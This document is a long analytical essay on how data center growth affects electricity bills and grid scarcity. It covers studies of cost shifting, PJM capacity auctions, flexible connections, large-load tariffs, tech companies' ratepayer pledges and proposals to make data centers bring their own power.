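The 1.64-cent increase is based on 2023 weather. With other years' weather, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. The model also assumes that Texas builds the cheapest combination of new plants and power lines. If Texas could add plants and batteries but no lines, yearly investment would average $16.7 billion instead of $4.5 billion, and there would still be local shortages.

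Many announced projects will never open, but the increase in household bills might not shrink in proportion. With only a quarter of the announced load, the increase from wholesale prices is still 0.67 cents, about 60 percent of the increase with the full load.

The increase depends heavily on where developers can build new power plants. In the main case, they can add gas units only at sites that already have them. If they can also build beside the data centers, the total increase falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Most of the saving comes from lower wholesale prices, so owners of existing plants would lose much of what households save.

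Where data centers are built strongly affects how much demand the grid can meet. If nobody built new plants or lines, adding 5 gigawatts of demand in Houston, which is well connected to the grid, would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over the season. Adding just half a gigawatt in Childress, where IREN has its campus, would leave 496 gigawatt-hours unmet. Once the necessary plants and lines are in place, however, adding 5 gigawatts raises the average wholesale price of power by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour, wherever the data centers are.

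### Whether data centers cover their own costs

In a May 2026 report for E3, Beer and colleagues examined 11 studies and concluded that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, funded the report and reviewed it before publication.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that few quantitative studies exist and that many of them rely on correlations. E3 itself produced some of the most favorable evidence. One E3 study, for Virginia's legislative auditors, found that data centers did not shift costs to households or small businesses. Another found that Amazon's data centers paid their utilities an average of $3.4 million more per site than it cost to serve them.

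A data center can raise other customers' bills even if it receives no subsidy and pays for every line and substation it needs, because its demand can push up the market price that everyone pays for power. In PJM, this effect was large even in the industry-funded analysis by Beer and colleagues, which attributes about half of the jump in the 2025/26 capacity price to growth in demand, mostly from data centers. The market monitor attributes 63 percent of that auction's total cost to data centers.

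CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for E3's June report and reviewed it in advance. In the report, Bertolacini and colleagues model a single hypothetical 100-megawatt data center that buys power under Dominion's new rate class for its largest customers in Virginia. They assume that Dominion has no spare capacity and must add plants and transmission. Over the life of the equipment, the data center would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, leaving a $37 million benefit for other customers.

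The benefit would become a loss if costs were only 5 percent higher. Bertolacini and colleagues estimate a benefit of $166 million with cheaper sources of power and a loss of $92 million with more expensive ones.

Even the $37 million, spread over all of Dominion's sales, comes to only $0.000027 per kilowatt-hour, or less than 3 cents a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The comparison covers only the data center's own costs and payments, so it leaves out any effect on the price of power that Dominion buys for everyone else.

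A very small rise in market prices would cancel the benefit. PJM's energy price averaged $72.68 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. If Dominion buys a quarter of its power at market prices, an increase of about 0.15 percent would offset the $37 million. PJM's forecast for 2025/26 included 7,927 megawatts of data centers, equal to about 79 projects of this size. If each contributed equally to the 15 percent increase that Kay and colleagues estimate for northern Virginia, one project would raise prices by about 0.2 percent. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a data center could cover its own costs and still leave Dominion's other customers slightly worse off.

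### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they include different costs and savings.

| Estimate | Years | Savings from spreading fixed costs | Higher market price for power that others already buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Included | Only if prices rise more in the host state than in its region |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | Included | Mainly if prices rise more at the host utility than elsewhere |
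| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 2020–2025 | Included | Mainly if prices rise more at the host utility than elsewhere |
| Kay and colleagues | 2021–2028 | Left out | Included |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2030 | Data centers share the cost of new lines | Included within Texas |
| Bertolacini and colleagues | One future project | Included | Left out |

Comparing places can hide a price increase that they share. If data centers in Virginia raise the price of power in Virginia and North Carolina by the same amount, a comparison between the two states shows no effect. Kay and colleagues find that trade spreads price increases to regions with few data centers. Watten and colleagues checked for effects on neighboring states and found a small increase that wasn't statistically significant. But the highway plan was almost useless for predicting data centers in neighboring states, with an F statistic of 0.6,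 so this result is weak evidence either way.

Both teams could therefore be right. Data centers may have raised wholesale prices across large regions while helping host states spread the cost of local wires. Households throughout those regions would then face higher power prices, but only those in host states would have savings on local wires to help offset them.

The studies also differ in time horizon. Kay and colleagues measure the effect of added demand when the supply of power plants is fixed. Watten and colleagues argue that lasting demand leads companies to build new plants, which have often been cheaper per unit than the old ones. Prices could therefore rise at first and fall later, in which case the plant owners' gain would be temporary (a quasi-rent). But Watten and colleagues warn that backlogs for gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals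 have made new supply more expensive. If utilities build for data centers that never open, fixed costs would be spread over fewer sales than planned, and other customers could pay more instead of less.

Market type matters for a similar reason. According to Watten and colleagues, new demand lowers average prices if the cost of producing one more unit of electricity, plus the cost of keeping enough plants available, is below the current average cost. This assumes that companies are free to build new plants. PJM appears to meet the cost condition easily, since energy and capacity there cost about 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour together in the first half of 2026, roughly half the average US household price. But when companies can't build quickly, new demand raises the price of nearly all the power that PJM's utilities buy, including power they would have needed anyway.

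### What newer data could settle

Most of the evidence on retail prices predates the ninefold jump in PJM's capacity price, which took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues and Meeks and colleagues both use data that end in 2024.

*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google's charitable arm, finds that average household electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024. In 2025 they rose by 6 percent, or 2.6 percent after inflation, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*.

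Data centers are only one possible cause of higher bills. The same article, drawing on the Berkeley researchers' newer data, lists higher fuel and wholesale costs as a main driver in 21 states, local distribution costs in 16 and storm repairs in 9. Data centers contribute to some of these costs because they raise wholesale prices, but they don't cause others, such as repairs after a hurricane in Florida.

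Comparing utilities within PJM could show how data centers affect bills. Some utilities own most of the plants they need, while those in states like Maryland and New Jersey have to buy capacity at the auction price. Both groups faced the same jump in that price in June 2025. If higher market prices are the main way that data centers raise bills, household prices should have risen much more in the group that buys capacity. Researchers could then use the market monitor's estimates to work out how much of the gap is due to data centers.

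Savings from spreading fixed costs will take longer to reach customers, because a utility can keep the extra revenue until its next rate case. A study that ends in 2026 could count the higher market prices and miss most of the savings. Researchers will probably need several years of data after 2025, including at least one rate case for each utility.

They also need to know how much power data centers actually use. To compare data centers with other customers, Watten and colleagues had to assume that data centers run at half their capacity, while Kay and colleagues tried several assumptions. Utilities already have the meter readings. Dominion's new rate class takes effect in 2027. If Virginia's regulators published its sales, revenue and costs each year, anyone could check whether the largest customers pay as much as they cost to serve.

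## How long the scarcity will last

A shortage that lasts three years is worth much less to the owner of a scarce asset than a permanent one. Power plant owners in PJM may be collecting as much as $15 billion of rent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that rent is worth about $37 billion today if it lasts three years, about $114 billion if it lasts fifteen, and $150 billion if it never ends.

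### Slow equipment and slower lines

One reason to expect a long shortage is the wait for power plant equipment. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) says the wait for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect a plant to the grid, has grown from 18 months to three or four years. Developing a gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24, while a gigawatt of new data centers can appear in 12 to 18 months.

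New plants also have to get through the queue to connect to the grid. Plants that opened in 2024 and 2025 had typically applied 5.2 years earlier (Heidari 2026, *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*). Most plants that apply never open, and only 13 percent of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

Gas capacity in US grid connection queues rose 86 percent in a year, to 253 gigawatts. If gas projects are completed at their past rate, about 17 percent, companies will build 43 gigawatts. That is slightly less than the 49 gigawatts that the research institute EPRI projects data centers will add to US peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

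PJM says its paperwork is no longer the main obstacle to new projects. About 57 gigawatts of projects have finished its studies and have signed or received connection agreements. Since 2020, developers have canceled agreements for another 24 gigawatts, more than half of it gas. PJM has an interest in blaming suppliers and local permits, since critics blame its queue, but the cancellations suggest that permission to connect often isn't enough to get a project built.

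Most of the new supply proposed to PJM would come online in the early 2030s and is still in early permitting, according to Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary* (2026). PJM is also planning a special purchase of new capacity. The May version of that plan gave winning projects until June 2032 to start running (Aurora, 2026). A new fast track, which would connect up to ten large plants a year within 36 months according to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026), may help sooner.

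Power lines may take longest of all, up to 15 years by the International Energy Agency's estimate.

### What equipment makers can charge

Makers of turbines and transformers profit from the shortage too. PJM says turbines and high-voltage equipment have raised the cost of a new gas plant more than general inflation has. It doesn't say how much of the increase is profit and how much covers the makers' own higher costs.

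The 100-megawatt project gives a rough limit on how much extra an engine maker could charge. Suppose gas engines would let the project open a year before its grid connection is ready. On the terms IREN got from Microsoft, that year is worth $120 million, and on-site gas costs $59 million more than grid power. The maker could therefore add up to $61 million to the price of the engines, or about $535,000 for each of the 114 megawatts, before the developer would rather wait for the grid.

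A power company has less reason than a data center developer to pay more to open sooner. Opening a plant a year sooner earns it about $119,000 per accredited megawatt in PJM capacity payments, plus any profit from selling electricity. Data center developers can probably outbid power companies for scarce equipment, which would delay the plants that could end the shortage for everyone else.

The makers' gain is temporary (a quasi-rent) because they can build more factories. But they may expand cautiously, since a factory that opens just as the AI boom ends could sit idle for years.

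### Demand forecasts

PJM expects its summer peak to rise by about 82 gigawatts over 15 years, to 239 gigawatts. It estimates that data center demand alone could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). PJM executives warned that supply could fall as much as 60 gigawatts short within a decade without unprecedented action to get plants built (Bloomberg, *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom*, 2026).

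Near-term forecasts depend on what utilities tell PJM, and those reports have varied widely. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, calculated that utilities were asking PJM to add 32 gigawatts of large loads to its forecast for 2028, compared with about 19 in the previous forecast.

Utilities then began to lower their forecasts. Exelon, ComEd's parent company, cut its "high probability" data center load by 40 percent, to 11 gigawatts, which its finance chief attributed to contracts that screen out speculative projects (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*). By November, enough utilities had lowered their forecasts that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM's special purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center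 backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

PJM's formula adds about 0.94 accredited megawatts to the target for each megawatt of peak demand. If lower forecasts explain the whole change, utilities have removed about 6,600 megawatts of expected demand, equal to roughly 31 percent of the data center load in the forecast for the 2028/29 auction.

Some of that demand may only be delayed. When PJM trimmed its forecast in January 2026, Jefferies told clients that the cut reflected delays and "NOT weakness in demand," according to Utility Dive. It expected prices to stay at the maximum even if PJM bought another 10 gigawatts. The fall cuts make that prediction less certain, because they would nearly eliminate the shortfall and PJM's demand curve is steep. Some of the missing demand may never have existed. PJM's stricter test for near-term projects can also lower its forecasts even if developers'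 plans don't change.

The shortage can ease in the near term and still last a long time. In S&P Global's February 2026 model, changes to PJM's load forecast reduced capacity prices at first, but 8 percent more demand in 2040 raised that year's price by $104 per megawatt-day. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* argues that lower demand now also gives suppliers time to catch up.

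PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction on December 9, before it publishes its next forecast in January. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone the auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM wants to go ahead, citing the price caps and the disruption a delay would cause. If the lower forecasts are right, going ahead could give plant owners another year of high payments for demand that utilities no longer expect.

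### Canceled projects and other locations

After the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data centers faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Those projects haven't been canceled, and many would never have opened anyway. The total is nearly four times the growth EPRI projects by 2030.

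When a local refusal cancels a project, demand for electricity falls, which hurts power plant owners. But if the developer still wants to build, it has to compete for a site that already has approval, which helps the owners of those sites.

Developers can also build in other regions, which limits what the holder of a scarce connection can charge, although data centers that need to be near customers or other data centers have fewer alternatives.

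### Generating power on site

A developer can also avoid the queue by making its own electricity. Gas engines and turbines are the usual choice, but buyers have to wait for those too, up to two years for engines. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, avoid the wait for turbines but still need a gas supply.

Solar panels and batteries need no gas, but powering the 100-megawatt project with them would cost about $215 million a year more than grid power, at the Texas prices in Newkirk and colleagues' model. A developer earning as much per megawatt as IREN would rather wait for the grid, while one earning $20 million per megawatt would pay the extra cost.

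### Connecting early and cutting back

With a *flexible connection*, a data center connects early and agrees to cut its draw when the grid is short of power. This works because utilities build for a peak that occurs in only a few hours a year, so some of their plants are idle the rest of the time.

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, modeled how much room this creates in the United States. They kept the country's power plants and batteries as they were in 2024, added new load that runs around the clock, and placed it in whichever of 16 regions would need the fewest cuts. They used the model to find the hours when the new load would have to use less electricity.

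| New load (gigawatts) | Share of its energy cut | Hours with cuts each year | Longest cut (hours) | Regions with a cut deeper than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 16 | 5 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 13 | 15 |
| 150 | 1.5% | 459 | 26 | 15 |

The hours are national averages, and some regions do much worse. At 150 gigawatts, the longest cut in one region lasts 137 hours.

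The grid can supply the first 10 gigawatts of data center demand without any cuts, mainly because batteries in California, Texas and the southern Mountain region can discharge at more useful times. At 50 gigawatts, data centers still lose very little energy, but in most regions they must stop using the grid almost completely for at least one hour. That is much harder than the three-hour, 25 percent cut that one AI data center has demonstrated.

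The deep cuts that Johnson and colleagues emphasize may cost less than one would expect. At IREN's price, the 100-megawatt project earns $970 million a year, so shutting it down completely for 16 hours would lose about $1.8 million of revenue. A gas plant big enough to cover its full load would cost nearly $300 million at SemiAnalysis's estimate.

A battery wouldn't pay for itself either if it were used only to cover the cuts. To run the project for eight hours, the longest cut in any region at 50 gigawatts, it would need to store about 912 megawatt-hours. Saving $1.8 million a year for 15 years would justify spending only about $15 per kilowatt-hour of storage, far less than batteries cost. However, these figures could understate the damage from a sudden shutdown, especially if the data center's operator has promised customers constant service.

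Location is a bigger obstacle. Developers have announced about 13 gigawatts for the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but the model would put less than 4 there. If the announced projects were built, data centers in the region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year and lose about 2 percent of their energy. Six regions, including Texas, couldn't serve their projected load without cutting more than 0.1 percent of it.

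An industry alliance that includes Google and NVIDIA says flexible operation could make room for about 100 gigawatts. Johnson and colleagues think that is about twice the practical limit, even with ideal locations. They call their estimates upper bounds, partly because the estimates leave out bottlenecks on lines within each region. But they assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which pushes the estimates down. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, whose funders in the electricity industry profit from building plants and lines.

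Flexible connections can still help the owners of existing plants. In the model, relying on those plants makes wholesale energy prices 4 percent higher at 75 gigawatts of new load than they would be if companies could build new ones, and 28 percent higher at 150 gigawatts.

### Trading the cuts

If every data center has to cut its electricity use by the same percentage, some will lose much more than others. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (Mahuze, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting one customer pay another to take on its share of the cut.

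Suppose two data centers each use 100 megawatts, and the grid operator needs them to cut 100 megawatts in total. The first is training a model and loses $1,000 for each megawatt-hour it goes without. The second is answering users' requests and loses $5,000. If each cuts 50 megawatts, the power they still receive is worth $300,000 an hour. If the first shuts down and the second keeps running, that power is worth $500,000 an hour, or 1.67 times as much. The second would pay up to $250,000 an hour to avoid its 50-megawatt cut, and the first would accept anything above $50,000 an hour to make that cut instead.

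A real market would also have to avoid overloading power lines. Mahuze and colleagues prove that trading can produce any pattern of power cuts that a planner with complete information could choose within the grid's limits. On three test networks, including a simplified New York grid, trading raises the value of the power that customers still receive by a factor of 1.41 to 1.83.

The result assumes that customers report their losses honestly, and payments that encourage honesty might require an outside subsidy. The gain also depends on how much customers' losses differ. Mahuze and colleagues cite a Texas survey in which an interrupted megawatt-hour costs households about $4,000 and small businesses as much as $667,000. At IREN's price, a data center earns only about $1,100 from a megawatt-hour of computing. If that is close to its full loss from an interruption, its power should usually be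 among the first to be cut.

### What a firm connection is still worth

The holder of a firm connection, which has no required cuts in power use, can charge a developer no more than the cheapest available alternative would cost. For the 100-megawatt project, that limit depends on which alternatives the developer can get.

| Alternative to a firm connection | Limit per year at IREN's price | Limit per year at $20 million per megawatt |
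|---|---|---|
| Wait another year | $120 million | $1.15 billion |
| Solar and batteries | No lower than waiting | $215 million |
| On-site gas engines | $59 million | $59 million |
| Flexible connection, 2% of energy cut | $19 million | $40 million |
| Flexible connection, 0.1% of energy cut | $1 million | $2 million |
| Equally good site elsewhere | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The flexible connection makes the biggest difference because it still lets the developer buy cheap grid power almost all the time. Even New England's proposed rules would currently require cuts in about 1 percent of hours. Shutting down each time would cost about $10 million a year at IREN's price.

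These limits hold only if a flexible connection is available. If the local line is already full for much of the year, cutting power use for a few hours won't free enough capacity, and the developer may have to use gas engines or wait a long time. The holder of a firm connection can then charge much more.

### Which gains could last

Most of the gain to existing power plants looks like a quasi-rent that could last into the early 2030s, or end sooner if utilities keep cutting their forecasts. Some of it may persist, however, because prices have to cover the cost of new plants over the long run. If turbines stay expensive, the owner of a plant built when they were cheap will keep earning more than the plant cost to build.

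A place in the grid connection queue is a less secure advantage because it loses its value once other developers can connect just as quickly. Flexible connections could allow this before anyone builds a new power plant.

Land beside existing high-voltage lines is the most likely to earn a lasting scarcity rent. Turbine makers can expand production, but the supply of this land can grow only when new lines are built, which can take 15 years. To earn the rent, a site needs a line with spare capacity or an existing right to use the line. Zoning approval and nearby fiber make a site even harder to replace.

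SDC's $615 million purchase of Twin Creeks in Northern Virginia depends on that kind of advantage. At a 10 percent discount rate, the price makes sense if the site's advantages are worth about $62 million a year indefinitely. If they last only three years and the land then falls back to an ordinary price, they would have to be worth almost $250 million a year.

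## Whether rate rules can return the gains to the public

Much of the value of a scarce grid connection exists because regulators make utilities sell connections at cost. Regulators could in principle charge more and pass the money on to the public. So far they have mostly tried only to stop data centers from adding to other customers' bills.

### What a large-load tariff covers

A *large-load tariff* is a set of prices and contract terms that a utility applies to very large customers. Without one, a utility might build $100 million of lines for a data center that uses half the power it asked for, or never opens. Each part of the tariff covers a different risk of this kind.

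| Term | What the customer must do | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | Pay for a set share of the power it requested, used or not | It asked for too much |
| Contract length | Stay for 10 to 20 years | It leaves before it has paid for much of the equipment |
| Exit fee | Pay a lump sum to leave or shrink early | The utility can't find another customer |
| Upfront payment | Pay for its own line or substation before construction | The data center never opens |
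| Collateral | Post cash or a bank guarantee | It goes bankrupt and can't pay the other charges |
| Separate customer class | Pay prices based on what large customers cost to serve | The next rate case moves its costs onto households |

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that the number of active and proposed large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). The average size at which a customer falls under the rules has also risen. A higher cutoff spares ordinary factories but leaves more mid-sized data centers on the old terms.

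AEP Ohio's tariff, approved in July 2025, makes new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request for up to 12 years. Dominion's new rate class in Virginia, which takes effect in January 2027, requires customers of 25 megawatts or more to sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and at least 60 percent of their contracted generating capacity. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because Dominion can use a spare power plant to serve other customers, while a line to one campus may have no other use.

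At full use, a data center that contracts for 100 megawatts on these terms would owe $17.4 million a year for transmission and $11.9 million for generating capacity, a total of $29.3 million. It would also pay for the energy itself and local wires. Because Dominion's actual charges have many parts, this estimate uses PJM's average transmission cost of $19.88 per megawatt-hour and its latest capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day.

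If its demand never rises above 50 megawatts, it owes

0.85 × $17.4 million + 0.60 × $11.9 million ≈ $21.9 million.

Without the minimums it would owe $14.6 million, and other customers might have to cover the missing $7.3 million. But a data center that draws the full 100 megawatts half the time would probably pay close to the full $29.3 million, because the utility has to be ready for its peak.

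If the customer left after four years and its exit fee equaled the minimum payments for the remaining ten years, it would owe $219 million. A company that has spent $3.8 billion on buildings and chips could pay that, but a shell company that owns only an application couldn't, so the collateral matters as much as the fee.

Some risk remains even if a customer stays for all 14 years. If the utility recovers the cost of a line over 40 years, 65 percent of that cost is still unpaid when the contract ends.

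### Covering a cost and sharing a rent

A tariff can recover the full cost of serving a data center without capturing any of the scarcity rent. Suppose the 100-megawatt project from earlier sections costs a utility $20 million a year to serve, and the tariff collects all of it. Other customers are no worse off. But connecting a year sooner is still worth $120 million on the terms IREN got from Microsoft, and the developer and the landowner divide that between them.

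To share the rent, regulators would have to charge data centers more than it costs to serve them. A surcharge of $10 million a year, credited to other customers, would leave the project well worth building, since its surplus is $120 million a year. Of the measures described above, Virginia's new electricity tax comes closest to this. It would take about $7.8 million a year from the project, but the money would go to governments and not be credited to customers' power bills.

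The usual objection to a surcharge on data centers is that regulators are supposed to base utility rates on cost. If a commission may charge data centers more because they can afford it, it might do the same to a steel mill in a profitable year. A surcharge in one state also gives developers a reason to build in another. Both arguments are stronger against a large surcharge than a small one, particularly where a developer's alternative is a longer wait for power.

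Ordinary tariffs also don't charge data centers for raising the market price of other customers' power. The market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the costs in PJM's latest capacity auction to data centers, or about $293,000 for each of the 21,470 megawatts of data centers in the forecast. The 100-megawatt project, which draws 114 megawatts from the grid, would owe roughly $33 million a year if it had to reimburse other customers. That is a little over a quarter of its surplus at IREN's price, and about 3 percent of the surplus if computing earns $20 million per megawatt.

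Reimbursement by technology companies would protect households, but the owners of existing power plants would still receive the higher price.

### What the companies have promised

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a promise at the White House to keep data centers from raising Americans' electricity bills (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

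Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers, from plants that are "new or otherwise additive." They also agree to pay for all the grid upgrades they need and to negotiate separate rates, under which they pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not. The other two promises concern local jobs and lending backup generators to the grid in emergencies. The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) goes further, saying the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs won't increase household electricity costs.

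Nobody can take a company to court for breaking the pledge itself. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that no statute or regulation backs the pledge, so the main penalties are political and reputational. Another law firm, McDermott, also calls it nonbinding in *White House's “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*.

The promise to pay for unused power is the easiest to make binding, because a state commission can write it into a tariff or approve a contract that contains it. The promise to bring new power is much harder to define. Perkins Coie points out that the pledge doesn't specify what counts as new, and that a contract with a plant already under construction could arguably qualify. In the January deal between Vistra and Meta, most of the power comes from nuclear plants that were already running, and on a strict reading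 only the part from upgrades counts as new.

Some companies had already made their own promises. In January, Microsoft said in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) that it would "pay our way" so that its data centers don't increase other people's prices. It explains elsewhere that this includes paying rates high enough to cover its electricity and its share of infrastructure costs. But that share is open to dispute. Microsoft signed the pledge to pay for all the upgrades its data centers require, yet in September it was keeping open the option to appeal Virginia's decision to assign some transmission costs directly to customers like itself. It could honestly believe that the commission had got its share wrong.

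Anthropic wasn't among the seven, but its February promise is the most ambitious. In *Covering electricity price increases*, it commits to paying for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly charges. Where it hasn't yet brought new generation online, it also promises to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects," the cost that ordinary tariffs leave out (quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*).

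The value of a company's promise to cover its effect on electricity prices depends on how it estimates that effect. PJM's latest auction ended at the maximum price with a shortage of about 6,800 megawatts, so removing one 100-megawatt data center would not have changed the price. Every company could therefore correctly calculate that its own project had no effect on the capacity price, even though data centers together added billions of dollars to capacity costs. A promise to cover price effects means little until it specifies whether the company will pay a share of the combined effect or only the effect of its latest project.

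*Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy experts told Politico the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price increases. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. PJM buys capacity for data centers and households together, at one price, so the companies can't protect households by paying more for their own power, at least until enough new plants are running.

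### PJM's special purchase

PJM has been trying to buy new capacity without raising the price it pays to old plants. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for an emergency auction. On July 31, PJM filed its plan with FERC for what it called a *reliability backstop*, a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831-megawatt gap left by the 2028/29 auction.

The amended version offers contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to PJM (2026). At that limit, filling the whole gap would cost

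6,831 × $555 × 365 ≈ $1.4 billion a year.

That is far less than the extra $13.3 billion that lifting the cap in the ordinary auction would have cost, because the high price doesn't go to every existing plant.

The special purchase also offers investors a price that can last long enough to pay for a plant. At $555 a day, capacity payments would cover the construction cost of a gas plant in about 13 years, before interest, compared with 22 years at the latest auction price. The purchase's weakness is its timing, since most new plants can't be ready for 2028.

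Most of the dispute over PJM's plan to buy power has been about who pays. *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar, 2026) reported on September 1 that Maryland's ratepayer advocate thought the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs. FERC suspended the purchase for five months on September 29, the day before PJM had planned to start taking offers. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" its plan, while *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes a partial approval that focused on how PJM would divide the costs.

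The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to comply promptly with FERC and tied the changes to the March pledge. The department wants large users to pay for the new generation, which they could build, bring or buy.

PJM filed its amended plan on October 29. It now proposes to take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10. It would divide the cost among regions according to how much their large loads are expected to grow between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 delivery year. If one utility's area accounted for 40 percent of that growth, electricity suppliers there would pay 40 percent of the cost. Their share would be about $550 million a year if PJM bought the full amount at the price limit.

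Those suppliers also serve households. PJM can assign the cost to the right part of the grid, but state regulators decide which retail customers pay it. According to Howland, PJM acknowledged in its original filing that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers. A state with a separate customer class for data centers could assign the cost to that class, but in a state without one, households may pay some of it.

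The shares also depend on a forecast, so an area could owe money for years for data centers that never open. That gives utilities a reason to report growth cautiously, whereas until recently they had more to gain from reporting every request. This may partly explain why they have cut their forecasts. If the purchase shrinks to 630 megawatts, as Jefferies analysts think it could, its maximum cost would fall to about $128 million a year.

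### A separate auction for data centers

Bowring wants to go much further and take data centers out of the ordinary capacity auction. Under his plan, they would first try to contract for their own generation. PJM would then hold separate auctions for 15-year contracts for those that couldn't.

The example from the section on plant owners shows how much a separate auction for data centers could save ordinary customers. A grid has 100 megawatts of existing plants, whose owners would accept $30 per megawatt-day, while new plants need $300. Ordinary customers need 95 megawatts and data centers need 10. In a single auction the price is $300, and ordinary customers pay $28,500 a day. If data centers have to buy their 10 megawatts from new plants in a separate auction, they pay $3,000 a day. The price for ordinary customers stays at $30, so they pay $2,850 a day and existing owners lose all their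 rent.

This works only if existing plants can't move to the other auction. Suppose their owners sell 10 megawatts directly to data centers. Ordinary customers are left with 90 megawatts when they need 95, and their price goes back up to $300. The separate auction would therefore need a strict rule on what counts as new, which the White House pledge lacks.

A separate auction also can't add new power plants in the first few years, because there isn't time to build them. Until then, some data centers would have to wait, generate their own power or accept interruptions. Bowring argues that the plan is good for the big technology companies too, because it gets them capacity and reliable service. His argument is more convincing for the early 2030s than for 2028.

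Plant owners could object that data centers aren't uniquely to blame for a shortage. If a region is 5 megawatts short, 5 megawatts of air conditioners are as responsible as 5 megawatts of chips. Liu and Mays (2026) make a version of this argument in *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*. In their view, a higher market price encourages investors to build and moves money from buyers to sellers, but doesn't by itself show that a new customer has imposed an unpaid cost, such as a grid upgrade that it needs and other customers pay for. They call shielding existing customers from the higher price a distributional policy.

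I think that description is right, but it doesn't count against the policy.

Governments can reasonably decide that households shouldn't pay billions of dollars to plants that would have run anyway. But they would have to defend that decision as a choice about who should have the money, which is harder before a regulator that forbids undue discrimination.

The monitor and consumer advocates in five states also want PJM to postpone its next ordinary auction. Bidding for the year starting June 2029 is due to run from December 9 to 15. In *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits*, the lawyer Junde Liu (2026) reports that the advocates' November 27 request to FERC argues that PJM's rules wrongly make it buy capacity for data centers that may never exist. FERC hadn't ruled by early December.

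The price in this auction can't go above $337.83 per megawatt-day or below $181.91. If PJM buys about as much as last time, a lower forecast could save buyers at most about $7.9 billion for the year, by moving the price from the maximum to the minimum. PJM's concern about disruption has some merit, because the auction is only about 30 months ahead of the delivery year and a delay would leave even less time to build.

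### Making data centers bring their own power

A *bring-your-own-capacity* rule makes a data center build or pay for enough generation to match its own demand. Ireland has such a rule, and PJM tried to introduce one. Howland reports that FERC rejected PJM's rule in October, along with most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. In July, PJM had also proposed a registry of large users whose power it could cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

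Liu and Mays built a model in August 2026 to work out when a rule like this helps. It has two neighboring capacity markets, one based on PJM and a smaller one loosely based on New York. Both draw on the same limited supply of turbines and transformers. Developers can build plants for the grid, and data centers can build their own, but every plant uses some of that equipment.

Their main result is an equation:

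P + γ = C + μ.

P is the capacity price everyone pays, and C is the normal cost of a new plant. μ is the scarcity rent on equipment, and γ is the extra a data center pays to build its own plant instead of buying capacity at the market price.

If companies are already building plants for the grid, P must be high enough to cover C + μ, so γ is zero and the rule mainly changes who builds the plants. But if a price cap holds P below C + μ, nobody builds for the grid. A data center that has to bring its own plant then pays the full cost, while one that doesn't pays only the capped price.

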